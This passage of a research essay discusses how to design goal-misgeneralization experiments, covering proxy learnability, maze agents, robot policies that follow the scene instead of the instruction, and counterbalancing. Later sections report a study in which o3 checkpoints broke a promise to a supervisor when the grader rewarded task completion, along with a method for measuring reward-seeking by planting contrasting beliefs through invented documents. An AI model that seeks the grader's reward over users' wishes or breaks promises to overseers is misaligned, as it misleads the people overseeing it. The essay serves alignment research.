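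The difference is probably in how easily the model connects the cue with the rewarded action. In ordinary text, phrases like "web index" and "reference" often occur near talk of looking things up, so pretraining may have linked them to searching before the first reward. The reward would then only have had to strengthen that link. Position had a similar advantage in CoinRun, where the agent could easily turn "right" into a move. The cue's description length doesn't measure how easily the model makes this connection, because it concerns only whether the feature is present.

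A designer would not have noticed the link by watching the untrained agent either, since it searched on no more than 0.4% of the maths problems with or without the search cues. A useful comparison would be to attach a meaningless string of the same length to the same factual questions. If the string had as little effect as the code cues, the code cues' poor results would come from a lack of useful associations. If it had more effect, their association with code would be discouraging the agent from searching.

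Yang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of question gave different results because a cue becomes associated with a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

The training method plausibly explains this, because it reinforces a tool call only if attempts that include it tend to earn more reward than the others. If running Python did not improve the agent's answers, training would not have reinforced its use after the cue. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit. A reward given only for complete success cannot teach a behaviour that the model hardly ever produces to begin with, but a more frequent and accurate reward can.

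But two tasks are very weak support for a general claim about competence. The agent learned only one of them, but they also differ in the tool, the kind of question and how useful the tool was, and any of these could explain the result. Each condition also had only one random seed. A better test would keep the tool and the cue the same and vary the difficulty of the maths problems, so that the agent learned to use Python well in some runs and badly in others. Researchers could also test copies of the agent saved during training to see whether its reliance on the cue grows with its skill.

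If the competence explanation is right, a weak agent can look safer than it is. It may ignore the proxy in the separating test only because it has not yet learned the behaviour the proxy would trigger.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. The robot studies here use imitation rather than reward, but they have the same problem of correlated cues. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, the model can choose the right movements from the scene alone.

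*APT* (2026) shows that the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it, where ε is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the model has seen the image. If the image always determines the instruction, ε is zero and reading the instruction does not lower the loss. *APT* argues that training drifts towards the policy that ignores the instruction because that policy is simpler. The bound holds whether or not this is true, but it does not by itself establish which policy training will find.

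Scores on familiar tasks can hide a model's failure to use its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave robot models new instructions in familiar simulated scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the object named in the instruction in 4.7% of trials and the object from the familiar task in 83.6%. For π0.5, a stronger model, the rates were 30.8% and 65.6%. Some of the new instructions involved unfamiliar objects, so low success alone could reflect a lack of skill. The high rates for the familiar object are better evidence that the models used the scene as a shortcut. In one group of tasks, removing that object from the scene raised the average success rate from 20% to 40%.

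These models can use language when a task requires it. In one set of training tasks, the scene was always the same and only the instruction differed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.9% of those tasks with the instruction and 10.0% without it. In another set, where the image was enough to identify the task, it succeeded in 98.4% with the instruction and 98.2% without it.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot arm with the model π0. The researchers fine-tuned the model on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, then gave it the instruction for one task with the camera in the other task's position. The robot succeeded in 20% of trials, and its shortcut reliance was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Shortcut reliance fell to zero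 and success rose to 75%.

The added demonstrations made the camera position an unreliable guide to what the robot should do, without ever showing either original task from the other camera. Exceptions can therefore work without containing the exact conflict in the separating test. But more variety does not always help. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

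The same demonstrations can lead to very different results depending on the pretrained model. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot models on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. SmolVLA, a small model, never attempted the task originally paired with the camera angle, while π0 did so in 99% of trials and π0.5 in all of them. General ability did not explain the difference, since the pretrained image-and-text model with the best average benchmark scores among those compared produced a robot model that often took the shortcut.

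SmolVLA completed the instructed task in only 10% of the conflicting trials and mostly failed without following either feature, so its result is less reassuring than it looks. On a real robot, where it was more capable, it took the shortcut more often when the cue was stronger. When only the colour of a cup matched the task in training, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and succeeded in 77.5% of conflicting trials. When a blue towel in the background also matched one of the tasks, it took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials and succeeded in 47.5%. The same change raised the shortcut rate of a version built on an older pretrained model from 17.5% to 100%. Each figure comes from one trained model.

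Gerigk and colleagues also reduced the shortcut with a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a classifier learns to identify the task from the model's visual features, and the method keeps changing those features to make the classifier fail. This makes the image a less stable cue to the task, so the model learns to rely more on the instruction. In the camera experiment, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero, and its success in conflicting trials rose from zero to 48%. Yet a linear probe trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features.

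## Choosing a feature pair and reading the result

The robot and tool-use studies measured how often a model followed a proxy. That rate depends on which feature the designer called the intended one, as well as on the model and the training method.

Suppose a designer trains 100 maze agents to reach a red cross, changing only the random seed, then gives each a choice between a red ring and a blue cross. Eighty-five agents follow the colour and 15 follow the shape. The misgeneralization rate is 85% if the designer wanted agents that go to crosses, but 15% if the designer wanted agents that go to red things. The agents and their training rewards are the same in both cases, because colour and shape always agreed in training.

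The experiment's result is the 85 to 15 split. Reporting it as a misgeneralization rate adds only the designer's label for which feature was the intended goal, so the rate means little unless readers also know which feature was easier to learn.

### What the experiment is for

Some experiments, like the coin experiment, aim to show that a competent agent can pursue the wrong goal. One clear case is enough to show this, so it is fair to choose a proxy that is easy to learn. Finding no misgeneralization is much less informative, and a designer learns little from it if the intended goal was also easy to learn. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that when the task was simple, models did not rely on the unintended feature even if the two features were strongly dependent.

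An experiment meant to estimate how often agents misgeneralize needs a proxy whose advantage in the testbed matches its advantage in the setting of interest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three similar grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that separated the two goals. When the proxy was reaching a corner of the maze or collecting keys, ordinary training produced misgeneralization until that share reached about 10%. When the proxy was reaching a dish that normally held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The choice of proxy could therefore change an estimate of how many exceptions a system needs by a factor of ten. Ease of learning may not be the only reason for the difference, since a mouse that reaches the dish ends the episode and loses the whole reward, while one that heads for the corner may still come across the cheese.

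The best pair for testing a remedy is one where agents without the remedy follow the proxy in a moderate share of cases. Suppose a remedy always divides the odds of following the proxy by about 7.4, which lowers the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 2. The drop in the percentage of cases where agents follow the proxy then depends on what that percentage was without the remedy.

| Agents following the proxy without the remedy | With the remedy | Difference |
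|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
| 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

With 100 agents in each group, a difference of 1.6 points is one or two agents, so the same remedy would look useless in the first and last rows.

### A maze with an adjustable proxy

Cheese on a Dish, a maze environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is one of the few reinforcement-learning testbeds that let the designer make one feature gradually easier to learn without changing anything else. The agent receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, while D identical grids mark the dish. Apart from these copies, the cheese and the dish play symmetrical roles.

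The extra copies contain no new information, but they make the dish easier to use. In a logistic model that starts with zero weights, the weights for the cheese and each copy of the dish grow equally, so the D copies together contribute D times as much as the cheese. Adam would not reduce this advantage, because all these weights have the same gradients.

This study's remedy is to replace the fixed mix of training levels with an adversary, a program that favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent goes to the dish, it scores far below the best possible on the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those levels more often.

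With one copy of the dish, all the methods were fairly robust, including ordinary training, even when few levels separated the goals. Adding copies made ordinary training misgeneralize significantly more but hardly affected the adversarial methods. A researcher who tested only one copy might have concluded that the adversarial methods were barely worth using. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six copies in their main experiments to get a clearer case of misgeneralization, and the adversarial methods had a much larger benefit there.

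D is a setting, not a measurement of learnability. To compare this maze with another testbed, a researcher would also need to know how much faster agents learn to find a dish with six copies than a dish with one.

### Measuring each feature alone

Before pairing two features, the designer can train a separate agent on each one, using the network and algorithm planned for the experiment, and compare how many steps each agent needs to learn it. The levels have to make the feature necessary, because an agent in a maze with only one object can earn full reward by going to it without learning its colour or shape. Colour-only levels therefore need two objects with random shapes and a reward only for the red one, and shape-only levels need two objects with random colours and a reward only for the cross.

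An agent's learning time also includes the time it takes to learn to navigate. Suppose navigation takes 5 million steps, recognizing red takes 1 million more, and recognizing a cross takes 3 million more. The totals are 6 and 8 million steps, so shape looks only a third harder than colour, although it takes three times as long to learn. Starting both runs from an agent that can already reach a single object in a maze would remove most of this distortion.

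Training on one feature at a time also does not show how two features affect each other. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learn the intended feature more slowly when the competing feature is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Brown and Young's maze agents and Wolnitza and Dellen's classifiers also made less use of one feature when they could rely on another. Separate runs can therefore rank two features, but they cannot show how one-sided the result will be when both are present. A small pilot with both features can show this, but its agents should not count towards the final result because the designer used them to choose the pair.

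Probing the untrained network takes less compute, but it cannot show that a feature is easy to turn into actions, as position was in CoinRun.

Some measures of availability also depend on the correlation between features. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the true label. When there were several shortcuts, the measure could not detect one that the network learned later than another. In the bird photographs, most of the birds were land birds, and this imbalance acted as an additional shortcut. A designer should therefore also measure other features that could guide the agent, such as a slightly brighter floor tile.

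For pretrained language models, description length is the best-supported measure of learnability, because the ratio of two features' description lengths predicted behaviour in experiments by Lovering and colleagues and by Cruz and colleagues. But it doesn't measure how easily the model connects a cue with an action, which probably determined which tags triggered web searches.

When these measures disagree, learning speed should usually count most, because it is the only measure that includes the step from detecting a feature to acting on it.

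### Adjusting the pair

If one feature is too easy to learn, the designer can change an object's size, its contrast with the floor or its colour coding, but such a change can affect both features. For example, enlarging a key from two pixels across to twelve makes its colour somewhat easier to find and also makes its shape recognizable for the first time. The designer should therefore repeat the single-feature runs after every adjustment.

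The measured ratio also applies only to the network that produced it. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* used a dataset called Windmill to vary the complexity of the intended feature. Models relied more on the unintended feature as the intended one became more complex, and less as model capacity increased. Hermann and colleagues, however, found that deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the datasets differ and the measures of size may too. Either way, a feature pair that is balanced for a small network may be unbalanced for a large one.

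Both features must also be visible in the separating test. Counting each object's pixels in a sample of the images the agent sees would have revealed the vanishing lines in the original gem maze. The designer can avoid the problem with colour channels by checking that each test object differs from the floor in every channel where the training goal did. A grey floor achieves this for pure colours, but many more of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents lost their skill on grey backgrounds.

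These checks cannot show what a particular agent detects. Putting a blue cross alone in the maze is informative only if the agent goes to the cross. An agent that doesn't may be unable to detect the cross, or it may have learned to pursue only red objects.

### Running the experiment both ways round

Counterbalancing means running the experiment twice, swapping which feature is intended and which is the proxy. When the features agree in every training episode, the designer can swap the labels without training new agents. If every agent follows one of the two features, the two misgeneralization rates add up to 100%, so their average is always 50%.

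A remedy that uses only perfectly correlated episodes, with no other information about what the designer wants, therefore cannot lower the average misgeneralization rate below 50%. If a remedy changes the split between colour and shape from 85:15 to 50:50, misgeneralization falls from 85% to 50% when shape is the intended feature, but rises from 15% to 50% when colour is. If the designer tests only the case where shape is intended, a method that merely weakens the preference for the easier feature will appear to fix misgeneralization.

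If training includes exceptions or other information about the intended goal, the designer has to train new agents for each direction, one group with exceptions that favour shape and the other with exceptions that favour colour. The dash and the number of spaces in Cruz and colleagues' film reviews show how much the direction can matter.

Counterbalancing can also cancel accidental advantages of particular objects. In the gem maze, agents trained on a yellow line choose between a yellow gem and a red line. A second group could train on a red gem and take the same test. The object that matches the training goal's colour would then be the yellow gem for the first group and the red line for the second.

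Suppose all the agents are indifferent but reach the gem 65% of the time, because the line is more often invisible. The first group would seem to follow colour in 65% of levels and the second in 35%. The average is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference.

### Two copies of a language model with reversed facts

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, uses this kind of reversal. It tests whether language models do what users and developers want or what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want, which is the same problem as in a testbed.

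The researchers separated the goals by changing what the model believed the grader and users prefer. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the second copy reversed the two preferences. Neither set of documents described how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

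Let R be the share of answers that use comprehensions. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

Suppose a model already tends to write comprehensions. It uses them in 90% of answers in the first condition, where the grader favors comprehensions, and in 70% in the second, where the grader favors loops. The difference is only 20 points, so most of the 90% comes from the model's existing habit. The first condition alone would suggest that the model nearly always follows the grader, but in the second it writes loops only 30% of the time.

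A rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to change, so Højmark and colleagues report most of the gaps in log-odds. A fall from 90% to 70% is a gap of 1.35 in log-odds, while a fall from 98% to 92% is a slightly larger gap of 1.45, although it is only six percentage points. Maze experiments could use the same scale.

Setting the grader against another party also makes it possible to tell whom the model is trying to please. In early tests, the documents described only one party's preference, and the model's behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party that was. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and began using comprehensions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that documents about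 comprehensions may simply make comprehensions more salient.

The researchers also tested honesty in checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
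|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looks less honest than the early one in the first column and more honest in the second. Together, the columns show that the late checkpoint's honesty depends much more on what it believes the grader rewards than the early one's does.

For the coding-style experiments, the team used three pairs of styles, six pairings of the four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and both directions, which gave 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little.

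Reversing the facts does not make the grader and the users equally easy to learn about. If the documents about the grader are more memorable, the grader has an advantage in both directions. Højmark and colleagues matched the amount of text and the number of documents for each party, but they acknowledge that other differences between the documents could matter. Comparing checkpoints helps because a constant advantage would not explain why the gap grew.

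They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. However, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four evaluations. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had weakened that preference without fully reversing it. The same could happen with a maze agent whose network favours colour from the start, so it helps to compare the agents with a baseline.

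### Comparing rules by description length

Counting how many agents follow each rule can hide how strongly they prefer it. *What they do when in doubt* compares this count with description length for sequence-to-sequence networks. Each type of network was trained on very few examples with 100 different random seeds.

In one task, the only training example turned a string of a's into a string of b's twice as long. A network could learn from this to double the length, to add a fixed number of b's, or always to give the same output. With ten a's in the example, 95% of simple recurrent networks learned to add. With twenty, 94% learned to double. Convolutional networks always repeated the training output. Changing the architecture or the length of the example could therefore reverse the result, whereas changing settings such as the networks' size and dropout reversed a preference in only 3 of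 136 cases.

With five a's, counting the seeds that followed each rule was almost useless, because only 4% of the recurrent networks followed the adding rule perfectly and none followed the constant-output or doubling rule. Description length could still rank the rules: the networks needed about 25 bits to encode outputs that followed the adding rule, 27 for the constant output and 73 for doubling. The networks were clearly biased against doubling, but adding and the constant output were nearly tied.

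A similar comparison could test whether the 85 agents that followed colour had also learned about shape. The designer could make two copies of each agent and train both on separating levels by supplying the correct moves, which would lead to the colour match for one copy and the shape match for the other. If the second copy learns almost as quickly as the first, the original agent had probably already learned a good deal about shape. Without the supplied moves, an agent that always goes to the colour match would rarely reach the shape match and receive the reward for it.

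Unlike the single-feature runs, this comparison uses levels that separate the two features, so it is a more sensitive measure of the agent's preference. But it isn't an independent measure of how easy each feature was to learn.

### Reporting a curve

Even a well-chosen feature pair provides only one data point. Hermann and colleagues measured their networks' shortcut bias at many combinations of availability and predictivity, averaging ten runs for each. A maze designer could do the same by varying an object's size or the number of grids that represent it, measuring the resulting ease ratio, and plotting the share of agents that follow the proxy against it.

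The learnability ratio at which half the agents follow the proxy is a useful summary. Suppose this ratio is one without a remedy, meaning the two features are equally easy to learn, and four with it, meaning the proxy is four times as easy. The remedy then offsets a fourfold advantage, which is more informative than one pair of failure rates with and without the remedy.

Each point needs enough seeds. If 8 of 10 agents follow the proxy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the agents may have no overall preference. If 85 of 100 do, the interval runs from 77% to 91%. More seeds cannot correct a fault that affects every agent, such as an invisible object.

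The curve also depends on training length. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish maze, when the goals were separated in 0.1% of levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing misgeneralization as it continued past 200 million steps. The designer should therefore report training length and the share of exceptions along with the ease ratio.

### Whether balanced pairs are realistic

Balancing the features could make the experiment artificial and lead researchers to underestimate the danger of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended objectives, partly because proxies can provide more frequent feedback. People also choose goals because they matter, regardless of how quickly a network can learn them.

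The objection is plausible even if proxies are no easier to learn than the intended goal on average. A real task usually has many proxies, and only one of them has to be easier than the intended goal. If there are nine proxies and each of the ten goals is equally likely to be the easiest, the intended goal is the easiest only one time in ten.

But knowing that the proxy is easier to learn is not enough to predict the result. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was easier both when the intended feature was the word "film" and when it was the number of spaces, but GPT-2 needed far more exceptions in the second case. Both pairs are realistic by the objection's standard, but researchers would draw very different conclusions from them about how hard misgeneralization is to prevent. If real goals are usually harder to learn than their proxies, researchers need to measure how much harder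 before they can build a representative testbed.

The disadvantage may also change during training. The early o3 checkpoint's honesty depended only slightly on what the grader rewarded, while the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily, so there may be no single realistic ratio even for one model.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to estimate real failure rates from balanced pairs, but researchers who choose an unbalanced pair still need to measure it. Balanced pairs remain useful for comparing remedies, because they make small differences easiest to detect.

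Measuring the imbalance is hardest for the goals people care about most, such as "do what the user means". Training a model on that goal alone would require a reward that distinguishes it from "do what scores well", and researchers don't have one. They could ask people to label a few hundred cases where the two goals differ, then measure each goal's description length. That would show how easily the model can recognize the intended behaviour, but not how readily it will adopt it.

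Researchers who cannot measure the real ratio can still test a remedy over a wide range of ratios. If the remedy works whether the proxy is as easy to learn as the intended feature or ten times easier, the exact ratio matters little. If it fails once the proxy is three times easier, anyone relying on it needs at least a rough estimate of the real ratio.
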